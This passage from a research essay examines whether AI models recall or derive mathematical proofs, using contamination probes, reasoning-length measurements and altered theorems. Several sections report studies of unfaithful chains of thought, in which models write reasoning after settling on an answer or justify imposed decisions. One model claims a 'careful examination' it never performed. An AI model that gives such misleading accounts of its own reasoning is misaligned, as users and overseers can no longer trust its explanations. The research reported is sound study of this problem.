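which is high when a model often answers correctly before it has written the answer anywhere. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the school problems and 0.06 on AIME. In Swahili it scored 0.30 and 0.00.

These are fairly small models, and larger ones may be able to do more internally. Still, the pattern suggests a check that *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* also describes. Without reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% of problems from MATH, past AIME exams and another well-known American contest, and its success rate was unrelated to difficulty. On more obscure contest problems, it did worse as difficulty rose. A model that calculates should struggle more with harder problems, so a flat success rate is a sign of memory. However, Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty itself, which makes the check somewhat less independent.

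### Changing one number, or only the words

Liu and colleagues also tried to separate memory from latent reasoning directly. They took the school problems that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts with no reasoning, and made two versions of each. For the first, they changed a single number, usually by 1 or 2, so that the old answer should be wrong. A model that recalls might still give the old answer. For the second, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded the problem without changing its meaning, which should make no difference to a model that reasons.

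In English, the models gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 27–32% of the renumbered problems when they wrote no reasoning, and on 16–25% when they did. After rewording, they still solved 70–86% of the problems without reasoning and 99–100% with it. Memory seemed to play a larger part in Swahili, where the models gave the old answer on 37–52% of the renumbered problems without reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recomputed them.

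The evidence for some memorisation is reasonable, although the rates are upper limits because about 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before. The evidence for recomputation is weaker because Liu and colleagues report how often the models repeated the old answer, but not how often they got the new one right. A model that gave a different wrong answer would therefore appear to have reasoned. Surviving a paraphrase doesn't rule out memory either, since Lan and colleagues found that stored answers often survive paraphrasing. The random arithmetic is much better evidence that latent reasoning exists, but it can't show how much the models used it to produce these answers.

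Researchers with a model's weights can look for recall inside it. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with meaningless rewards had raised its MATH-500 score. They copied internal values from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and checked whether the original answered correctly. Copying had a strong effect up to layers 18–20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They could also raise or lower performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those middle layers.

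This is probably the most direct kind of test for recall, but the labels are a problem. Yan and colleagues labeled a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. That assumes the training brought out stored answers, and the experiments with random tokens on OLMo give some reason to doubt this.

### Reasoning written after the answer

A model may settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it, so a chain of thought doesn't show that the model derived its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off chains of thought after each sentence and checking when the answer stopped changing. If it stopped well before the end, the remaining steps probably hadn't produced it.

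Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary factual questions. They asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no, with correct reasoning about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

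Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general lean towards answering yes or no. Of 4,834 pairs, 13.49% met this standard for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These rates cover only one kind of inconsistency. The researchers acknowledge that changing the order of the question might change which facts a model recalls, though in some pairs the model used the same facts and switched its argument.

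Measurements suggest that task difficulty matters a lot. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal values partway through the chain of thought. They compared these predictions with those of another language model that could read only the text so far. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the classifiers could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers long before the text-only model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved at nearly the same pace. Their measure of the mismatch for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so some mismatch remained even on hard questions.

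In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed the internal values of models that were deciding whether to use a software tool. A classifier could sometimes predict the decision before the first word of reasoning. Pushing the internal values towards the other choice changed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought then often justified the new decision. Tool use is very different from mathematics, but the experiment shows that a model can produce fluent reasoning for a decision that researchers imposed on it.

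A chain of thought may still reveal a source that the final answer leaves out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put hints into multiple-choice questions and tested twelve open models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the same holds for borrowed mathematical ideas, the raw reasoning that companies withhold could reveal much more about where a proof came from than the proof they publish.

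### From a final number to a proof

Competition problems show why the probe doesn't carry over easily. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem from the Putnam, an American university contest. It asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. The model found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2, and then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, was correct, but the model had proved almost nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar shortcuts on the 2024 exam, which was too recent to be in the models' training data. A model that gives a correct answer without valid reasoning may therefore have guessed it, recalled it or calculated it without writing out the steps.

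Nobody can guess a long proof this way, and no model can produce one without writing steps. A model reads the tokens it has already written before choosing the next one, so the proof itself can serve as a chain of thought. If a tester suppressed the separate reasoning and the model still wrote a correct proof, it might have derived the proof while writing it or recalled it, since a recalled proof would also have to be written line by line.

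A tester could instead ask for the decisive step immediately. For the clique problem, the tester might ask which theorem gives the lower bound and accept only a name as the answer. For Gowers's problem, the tester might ask what to use in place of the powers of m. With access to token probabilities, the tester could compare the probability the model assigns to the correct lemma with those it assigns to several plausible alternatives. These adaptations are untested. Lan and colleagues used questions with short answers, as did Liu and colleagues.

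The twins would be hard to make. Changing the numbers doesn't create a new problem when the theorem already covers every n, and changing the assumptions may make the theorem false or far more difficult to prove. Lan and colleagues say that the probe would work in other areas if someone could supply a suitable comparison set, which here would mean many unpublished problems with key steps about as hard to find. In their trials, the probe needed roughly 200 to 500 questions to give a clear result when it measured accuracy, and 50 to 100 when it measured token probabilities. Repeating one disputed problem a hundred times would show how reliably the model produces the lemma, but not how often it would do so for an unfamiliar problem.

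As with a match between whole proofs, how strongly a correct reply suggests recall would depend on how natural the lemma is. Immediately naming the Chevalley–Warning theorem would be weak evidence. An intricate construction would be much stronger evidence, because a model that hadn't stored it would have had to work out every detail internally.

If a model can't give the answer without reasoning, that is only weak evidence against recall. Qwen2.5-Math missed half of the MATH questions it had trained on when it couldn't reason. In the clique problem, GPT-5 gave Alon's proof only after a challenge, so even if it was recalling the proof, asking it for the key theorem at the start might well have failed.

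## What the length and cost of reasoning can show

Token count does not reliably show whether a model derived a proof or recalled it, because a model can derive a proof in few tokens or use many to recall one. A low count may still suggest recall, because a model that has stored a proof should only have to write it out. A high count may suggest derivation, because a model that has to find a proof should try several approaches and abandon most of them. Checking the count requires neither the model's weights nor its training data. Public arguments about AI proofs also cite token counts and costs, such as the $2,000 proofs among OpenAI's later releases and the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes.

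### Cheap proofs without recall

A short chain of reasoning may mean that the problem was easy, not that the model recalled the proof. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for nearly every model. Even if a model derived the lower bound in the clique problem without recalling it, the derivation could be short.

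The length of a run also depends on luck. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorted questions into three groups by how often models solved them, and found that correct answers tended to be shorter than wrong ones for easy and hard questions alike. Presumably a run finishes sooner if it happens to start with a good idea. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divided DeepSeek-R1's answers to MATH-500 into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. People only ask about the origin of a proof if it is correct, so the proofs they examine are already skewed towards shorter runs.

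Training can also shorten a model's reasoning on a problem without storing the solution to that problem. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that trained models kept their performance on a task after the researchers removed the reasoning tokens.

A tester also has to guess how hard the problem was for the model, and the intended solution can be a poor guide. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished problems, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. It had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. GPT-5.4 Pro retrieved its shortcut, but a model could also find one by itself, and its low token count would look just as suspicious.

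Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, question whether the length of a model's reasoning follows the difficulty of the problem. They used mazes because the number of operations a standard search algorithm needs to solve a maze measures its difficulty exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes from one generator, together with the algorithm's working. On new mazes from that generator, the model found a correct route 80% of the time, and the length of its working roughly followed the algorithm's. On mazes from a quite different generator, the relation disappeared. On grids with no walls, which are the easiest problems, the model solved 5 out of 100 and sometimes kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

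Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of reasoning depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and that it appears to match difficulty because of approximate recall. If so, a token count that matches a problem's difficulty would not be evidence of derivation. I would not apply this conclusion to large models without further evidence, because the model they studied learned only to imitate a single algorithm, and the *GIM* pattern holds across many general-purpose models.

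### Recall that takes a long time

Recall can take many tokens too, because reasoning helps models answer even simple factual questions, where there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on factual questions, mostly ones that need a single fact, and gave each model up to 100 tries per question with reasoning on and with it off. With reasoning on, the models got more questions right at least once, and in some cases the share nearly doubled.

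Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from related facts that the model writes down before answering. When the researchers extracted a short list of those facts, removed any statement of the answer and gave the list to the model with reasoning off, they recovered most of the benefit.

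*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored from facts it hasn't. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't state directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. A model might likewise recall a stored lemma only after writing pages about related theorems. GPT-5's faulty first attempts at the clique problem would be consistent with this.

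A model may also keep writing long after it has an answer. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The First Impression Problem* that a 14-billion-weight model first reached an answer to AIME 2024 problems after about 5,000 tokens on average, but wrote about 10,800 in total. They attribute much of the excess to what they call internal bias, an immediate guess that the model forms from the question alone. When its reasoning leads to a different answer from that guess, the model tends to recheck its work.

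To measure the guess, Dang and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times without reasoning. They split the questions into two halves by how far these guesses were from the answer the model gave after reasoning. On AIME 2024, the half with the larger gap took 24–43% more tokens, depending on the model. Difficulty probably isn't the main cause, although harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning, because the number of tokens before the first answer was almost the same however large the gap was.

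The second experiment by Dang and colleagues comes close to directly testing whether a model uses fewer tokens when it can recall the answer. They took questions about how often a letter occurs in a word and trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement giving the answer. For comparison, they trained it on statements about other questions. Training on the correct answer cut the average reasoning by 31%, from 600.8 tokens to 412.1. Training on a wrong answer, for a different group of questions, raised it by 28%, from 355.5 to 454.9.

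So a correct memory shortened the model's reasoning, but not dramatically. A stronger memory might shorten it more, since accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 76.6%, which suggests the model may not have learned every answer firmly in training. The results for wrong answers are probably more relevant to half-remembered proofs, because a model that recalls a slightly different theorem from the one in front of it might spend a long time trying to reconcile the two. That is speculation, however, because Dang and colleagues studied only questions with short answers, and they say internal bias isn't yet well defined for open-ended tasks.

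A model can still produce long reasoning on questions it was deliberately trained on. Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models on benchmark questions together with full chains of thought. The models didn't settle on one stored sequence, and their confidence rose about as much on similar unseen questions as on the training questions. The researchers suggest that the models had learned the methods rather than the particular texts.

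### Measuring effort inside the model

If the number of tokens is a poor measure of effort, it might help to measure the computation that goes into each one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining the stack of layers through which a model processes each token. Normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction, but a researcher with the weights can also convert any earlier layer's output into a provisional prediction. This already resembles the final prediction in an early layer when the token is easy, such as the second half of a stock phrase, but keeps changing until near the last layer when the token is difficult.

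Chen and colleagues measure the distance between each layer's prediction and the last layer's with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. A token settles at the first layer where this distance is 0.5 or less. If that layer falls in roughly the last 15% of the stack, they call it a deep-thinking token. The deep-thinking ratio of a text with T tokens is then

$$\mathrm{DTR}=\frac{\text{number of tokens that settle in the last layers}}{T}.$$

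They tested eight variants of open models on three mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and collected 25 answers per question. For each model and test, they sorted the answers into five groups by length and computed the correlation between length and accuracy across the groups. They repeated this with the deep-thinking ratio in place of length. The average correlation with accuracy was −0.594 for length and 0.687 for the ratio.

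The average for length doesn't show how much the correlation depends on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. On AIME 2025, the correlation for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.504 at low effort, −0.365 at medium and −0.961 at high. Without knowing the setting, a reader therefore can't tell whether a long answer is a good sign.

The deep-thinking ratio is a better predictor of accuracy, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether it separates recall from derivation. Recalled text might settle early. In one of their examples, the answer "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it, but copying a number from a few lines above is easier than retrieving a proof from the weights. The ratio's average correlation with accuracy was about 0.45 on AIME 2024 and 0.70 on AIME 2025, which could mean that models recalled some of the older answers with little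 effort. However, the average was highest, at 0.87, on GPQA, which is no newer than AIME 2024. Each correlation is based on only five groups, so the difference may well be noise.

### Could a fresh start have found the same solution?

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested whether the moment when a solution appears in a chain of thought is really the moment of discovery, as readers sometimes assume. He gave 89 problems from MATH to two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, for a total of 178 problem–model pairs. He cut each chain of thought at a series of points and let the model continue four times from each, with a further 1,024 tokens of reasoning. He then let the model start from scratch with the same total budget.

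The advantage of a partial chain of thought is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{advantage}(t)=\hat p(t)-\hat R(t+1024)$$

Here t is the number of tokens before the cut, p̂(t) is the success rate when the model continues from there, and R̂ is the success rate of fresh attempts with the given number of tokens. Bulut counted a partial chain as truly valuable if at least three quarters of the continuations succeeded, the advantage was at least 0.5, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens didn't already solve the problem. Only one of the 178 pairs qualified. In most of the others that had looked like breakthroughs, the remaining work had simply become short enough to fit in 1,024 tokens. But 84 of the 178 pairs had no breakthrough to find, because the model never solved the problem reliably.

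Long reasoning still saved tokens, and continuing it beat starting again in all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly. But in 11 of 13 cases with long partial chains, a fresh attempt with a larger budget also reached the required success rate. If stronger models behave similarly, a company that says its model derived a proof should usually be able to reproduce it by running the model from scratch with enough tokens. A second success wouldn't rule out recall, but repeated failure would suggest the first run had help or was very lucky.

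At the other extreme, the models solved 43 pairs with at most 16 tokens of earlier reasoning available. They may have recalled some of these solutions, since MATH is an old benchmark, or the problems may have been easy for them. The low token counts are consistent with either explanation.

Bulut also shows that a method can seem to judge a particular attempt when it is mostly detecting how hard the problem is. Bulut predicted whether each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions was correct using only the model's other attempts at the same problem. The probability of ranking a correct solution above an incorrect one was 0.873, about as good as published methods that use the model's internal values. In a second dataset, a classifier that used those values after only four tokens scored 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem, which is no better than chance. Length also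 needs to be tested between attempts at the same problem. Chen and colleagues' groups appear to mix questions of different difficulty, so part of their negative correlation may arise only because hard questions produce both long answers and wrong ones.

### Eleven runs at one problem

Repeated runs on a single problem remove that difficulty. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician who contributed a problem to FrontierMath's Tier 4, analysed eleven attempts at his problem by a model that Epoch AI identifies as GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort setting. The problem asks for an exact large integer in arithmetic algebraic geometry, and the official solution has seven steps. Every run started from scratch under the same conditions, and one of the eleven gave the right answer.

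Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* gives only a rounded figure of over 100,000 reasoning tokens per run. The transcripts of the ten failed runs ranged from 1,909 to 3,235 lines, so the shortest was about 41% shorter than the longest. That difference is bigger than the 31% reduction from a planted answer in Dang and colleagues' experiment. A tester who saw one short run and one long one could easily mistake ordinary variation for a sign of recall.

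The runs also divided their tokens differently. All eleven began with some algebra and small test cases, which took up 20–30% of the tokens. After that, the runs that ended in a computer program used 30–40% of their tokens to develop it, while the others used 25–30% for planning and expressing doubt. Three runs submitted estimates that were 6.4–6.8% too high, and two submitted zero. Only the successful run fully worked out the last step, a symmetry that makes much of the calculation cancel. Naskręcki produced the analysis with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the shares are approximate. Still, how a run divides its tokens seems more informative than the total.

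### What a published token count leaves out

Some models are wordier than others. On *OckBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right, while a much larger model in the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5% right. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models, whose weights are public, generally use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks. It therefore makes little sense to judge a closed model's proof by how many tokens an open model would have used on it.

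Effort settings create the same problem within one model. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter chain of thought may show only that the model stopped sooner. A low setting can make a derivation look like recall, and a high setting can add thousands of tokens of checking to a recalled proof.

Outsiders rarely see the raw reasoning, so they have to rely on the company's token count, which they can't verify. Even an accurate count doesn't show whether the model used its tokens to search for an idea, check a known one or rewrite the final text.

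Parallel runs make the token total even harder to interpret. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, Chen and colleagues report an average of 6,400 tokens for one attempt and 307,600 for a vote among 48 attempts. The vote used about 48 times as many tokens, although no single attempt involved more reasoning. A large total for a team of agents might come from one long derivation or from thousands of short attempts, one of which happened to recall a useful paper.

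Unreported failures distort token counts in the opposite direction, by making a proof seem to have taken fewer tokens than it did. Naskręcki's successful run used over 100,000 tokens, but it took eleven runs to get it, so the answer took more than 1.1 million in total. If a company publishes only the successful run, a reader who assumes that recall takes few tokens may wrongly suspect that the model recalled the proof.

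### The nearest attempt at a token test

No study from 2026 seems to have used token counts to detect memorised proofs. The closest is probably *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, in which Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model had trained on a given passage. They showed the model the passage, asked for the next word and counted expressions of hesitation in its reasoning, such as "wait" and "maybe". They expected more of these for unfamiliar text.

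In a first trial with 200 passages from books, the counts differed in the expected direction. In larger tests on four models, the method mostly failed. The average probability of correctly telling a seen passage from an unseen one was 0.481 for research papers and 0.558 for books, where 0.5 is chance. Hu and colleagues raised these figures to 0.694 and 0.748 by converting the whole reasoning text into a list of numbers and checking whether it resembled the model's reasoning about famous proverbs.

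What the model wrote was therefore more useful than how often it hesitated. But the method depends on seeing the reasoning in some detail. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, it caught 33% of the seen passages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. After another model had condensed the reasoning into a short summary, the method caught only 5% of the seen passages, which is no better than guessing.

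### Building a baseline from unpublished problems

A sound test would compare the length and cost of the reasoning in the disputed run with those of the same model's runs on proofs it can't have recalled. The testers would need to use the same model version, effort setting, prompt, tools and number of agents. They would also need unpublished problems about as hard as the disputed one, and they would run the model several times on each.

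Matching the difficulty is the hardest part. The model's own success rate can mislead, because it will be high on the disputed problem if the model has memorised the proof. The testers would then choose comparison problems that are too easy, and recall would no longer appear to save tokens. It seems better to have experts judge the difficulty before anyone runs the model, even though they can miss shortcuts, as the mathematician who wrote the FrontierMath problem did.

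Only successful runs belong in the comparison, because a short failed run may mean that the model gave up. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's failed runs averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level of problems and 73,900 on the hardest. Token limits also make the baseline look lower than it should, because they exclude successes that would have needed more tokens. Under the rules of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, for example, a model that reaches 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message.

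The number of runs needed depends on the model. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) calculated that 5 to 18 runs per question give a stable average at settings with fairly low randomness. Two models at a very random setting needed far more runs than the researchers could carry out. Research proofs probably vary more than the short puzzles in that study, so 18 runs may be too few.

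Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produced a disputed proof for 60,000 tokens. On the unpublished problems, its successful runs have a median cost of 200,000. Token counts are usually lopsided, with a few very long runs, so the testers work with their natural logarithms and find a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. The disputed run is then

$$\frac{\ln(200{,}000/60{,}000)}{0.6}\approx 2.0$$

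standard deviations below the median. Only about 2% of the baseline runs would be as cheap as this.

That doesn't make recall 98% likely. The likelihood ratio also depends on what recalled proofs cost, so the testers need a second set of equally hard problems whose solutions are known to be in the training data and which the model demonstrably remembers. Suppose these have a median cost of 120,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.8, because some stored proofs come out immediately and others only after a long search. The disputed run is about 0.87 standard deviations below that median. Dividing the heights of the two bell curves at 60,000 tokens gives

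$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{\frac{1}{0.8}\,e^{-0.87^2/2}}{\frac{1}{0.6}\,e^{-2.01^2/2}}\approx 3.9.$$

Someone who started at even odds of recall should now put its probability at about 79%, and someone who started at 1 to 9 should put it at about 30%. If the disputed proof had used 400,000 tokens, twice the baseline's median, the ratio would be about 0.47, which would only roughly halve the odds of recall.

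Averaging repeated runs on the disputed problem helps only a little, because it reduces only the variation between runs. The spread of 0.6 also includes differences between problems that the experts had judged equally hard. If the standard deviation is 0.33 for runs and 0.5 for problems, averaging ten runs on the disputed problem reduces the spread only from 0.60 to 0.51. Matching problems more closely by difficulty, or using a model whose token use follows difficulty more closely, would help more.

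The second set of problems may be the biggest obstacle. Outsiders can rarely assemble one for a closed model, and any proof they can show the model remembers is likely to be a famous one that it can write out unusually quickly. Using such proofs would underestimate the tokens needed to recall a proof from an obscure paper. Researchers could plant proofs in an open model during training and measure how many tokens it uses to recall them, as Dang and colleagues did with letter counts, but the results would apply only to that model.

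## Renamed, altered and false theorems

When a theorem is changed without being made harder, a model that recalls the proof should do worse, while one that derives it should do about as well as before. Renaming changes the symbols but not the mathematics, which tests whether the model relies on familiar wording. Altering changes the constants or conditions so that the old answer or proof no longer fits, which tests whether the model can work out a new one. Falsifying turns the theorem into a similar but false statement, which tests whether the model detects that the familiar argument fails.

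GSM-Symbolic (2024) used templates to put new numbers into school word problems. Liu and colleagues changed a single number in each school problem. Senatorov and colleagues redefined arithmetic, and the contamination signal on GSM8K disappeared.

### One theorem in four versions

A typical olympiad exercise is to prove that no whole number n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. The standard proof is by contradiction. Suppose some n does, and let p be the smallest prime factor of n and d the smallest positive exponent for which p divides 2ᵈ − 1. Then d divides n, because p divides 2ⁿ − 1, and d divides p − 1 by Fermat's little theorem. But n has no factor between 1 and p, so d must be 1. Then p divides 2¹ − 1 = 1, which is impossible.

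| Version | Statement | What happens to the old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No n > 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 | It works |
| Renamed | No ξ > 1 is a factor of 2^ξ − 1 | It works with ξ in place of n |
| Altered | Every n > 1 that divides 2ⁿ + 1 is a multiple of 3 | It needs a new step |
| False | Every n > 1 that divides 2ⁿ + 1 is a power of 3 | No proof exists |

In the altered version, p divides 2ⁿ + 1, so d no longer has to divide n. The new step is to square 2ⁿ. Since 2ⁿ leaves a remainder of −1 on division by p, 2²ⁿ leaves a remainder of 1, so d divides 2n. Since d is smaller than p, it shares no factor with n, so it must divide 2. Then p divides 2² − 1 = 3, so p is 3.

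The false version holds for 3, 9, 27 and 81, the first four numbers that qualify, and fails at 171 = 9 × 19. A tempting bad proof would remove the factors of 3 from n and repeat the argument on what is left. This fails because d may now contain factors of 3, as it does for p = 19, where d = 18 = 2 × 3².

A model that had stored the original proof could pass the renamed version by matching it to the original. It could also pass the altered version by recalling that the proof uses the smallest prime factor, then working out the squaring step itself. So even when good performance on variants rules out recall of a text, the model may still have recalled the method.

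### The Natural Number Game with scrambled names

The Natural Number Game is a Lean tutorial in which beginners prove elementary facts about whole numbers. It has 79 levels, from which *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) extracted 74 distinct statements. Players start with a few axioms, such as a + 0 = a and a + succ(b) = succ(a + b), where succ(b) is the number after b. In an early level, they prove that 0 + n = n, which isn't one of the axioms, by using induction. The case n = 0 follows from the first axiom. If 0 + b = b, then 0 + succ(b) = succ(0 + b) = succ(b), which gives the next case.

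Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, took 68 problems from the game and scrambled the names of every definition, operation, axiom and theorem. The result is the Obfuscated Natural Number Game. With made-up strings, the statement of 0 + n = n would change roughly like this:

```
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n
theorem kq7_wβx (n : Tz4ρe) : vm9 j3xe n = n
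```

The prompt also contains the scrambled axioms and the theorems from earlier levels, so the same induction still works. The first axiom becomes `vm9 a j3xe = a`. A model has to find the proof from these rules without being told that `vm9` is addition. A prompt in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) uses a milder renaming. It changes only the names of variables and hypotheses and keeps the theorem's name, so a model could still recognise the theorem.

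Li used six noise levels from 0 to 1. At noise level λ, the program replaced each character with probability λ^2.5 and also inserted and deleted some characters. Fewer than 2% of characters changed at level 0.2, about 57% at 0.8 and all of them at 1. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each level, and Lean checked the proofs.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o became less accurate when the names changed (p = 0.0001 and 0.024). Li found no statistically significant change for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.086, 0.157 and 0.308). All five models took longer on scrambled problems. Li concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o had relied on familiar names, while the other three could reason from the structure alone.

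The results support a weaker conclusion. Li gives the success rates only as a graph, and a p-value doesn't measure the size of a drop. GPT-5's p-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so the model may well have lost some accuracy too.

Harder notation could also explain part of the drop. A model has to copy each scrambled name exactly, and Lean rejects the whole proof if one character is wrong. Random strings usually break into more tokens than English words, so models may have spent some of the extra time writing names, though Li attributes it to a harder search. But partial scrambling sometimes hurt more than complete scrambling, even though half-familiar names should be easier to copy, which suggests that the names themselves also matter.

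The models that kept their accuracy may still have used memory. Scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic in place, as Li acknowledges, and a model could recognise it. Li reports that no model translated the names back or mentioned the standard axioms of arithmetic. But OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's raw reasoning, so for that model Li could check only the answers. Li suggests using entirely new axioms instead. It would also be useful to scramble theorems that the models are unlikely to have seen. If the models lost as much accuracy on those, the cause would be the notation.

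### New constants in Putnam problems

University contest problems are harder, and models have probably seen many of them. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam and uses programs to generate variants of 100 of them, an idea adapted from Srivastava and colleagues, who had varied the numbers in MATH. The programs change constants and variable names in 37 problems and only variable names in the other 63. Gulati and colleagues also reworded the problems.

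One problem from 2011 defines a kind of spiral on a grid and asks how many points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of such a spiral. The answer is 10,053. A variant replaces 2011 with 4680, which changes the answer to 23,398. The same proof gives both answers through the formula 5N − 2, where N is the largest coordinate. The variant can detect a model that memorized only the number 10,053, but not one that memorized the proof.

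Most models did worse on the variants. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 51% on the 100 original problems to an average of 43% over five sets of variants, GPT-4o fell from 30% to 22%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 28% to 27%. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, but the drop in its detailed results is 8 points. The scores depend only on final answers, and o1-preview often reached the right one through claims it hadn't justified.

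A second experiment gives a better idea of what memory does. Gulati and colleagues deliberately trained a model to simulate contamination, until it had apparently memorised the original problems. Its accuracy on the originals rose from 23% to 80%, and its accuracy on the variants rose from 12% to 33%. Because the problems and variants were the same before and after, differences in their difficulty can't explain why the gap widened:

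$$\text{extra gap after training}=(80-33)-(23-12)=36\ \text{points}$$

Memorising the originals also helped with the variants, as the rise from 12% to 33% shows. Some of this gain may have come simply from repeating memorised answers, since 63 of the variants had the same answers as the originals.

These figures also give a rough likelihood ratio for a single problem, if we assume for simplicity that the model solved a variant only if it also solved the original. After training, the model failed the variants of 47 of the 80 originals it solved (59%). Before training, it failed 11 of 23 (48%). A failed variant is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when the model has memorised the original, and a solved variant about 0.8 times as likely. The true difference may be larger, because the model could have seen some of these problems before the experiment and 23 problems is a small sample,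 but on these figures one failed variant is very weak evidence of memorisation.

### The same plan in a new setting

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) built a much larger set, PutnamGAP, using all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Each problem has one altered version and four renamed versions, which use helpful English words, unrelated words, misleading mathematical terms and random strings respectively. In a 1938 problem about the shape of a buoy, the misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea".

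The altered versions change the setting but keep the plan of the proof. The original problem asks for the proportions that give a buoy, made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The altered buoy has only one cone, and a different rule for which surfaces count toward the area. A solver still has to write down the area and volume, eliminate a variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and state the best ratio. But the best ratio of height to radius changes from about 0.89 to about 1.55, and finding the new one requires solving a cubic equation.

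Hao and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to make these versions. It broke each official solution into steps, described the method behind every step in general terms, changed the starting object and carried the change through to a new question. The researchers accepted a version only after all five separate o3 checks had approved it twice in a row. They then inspected a tenth of the accepted versions by hand and found no serious errors.

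| Model | Original (%) | Random-string names (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 21.4 | 13.8 |

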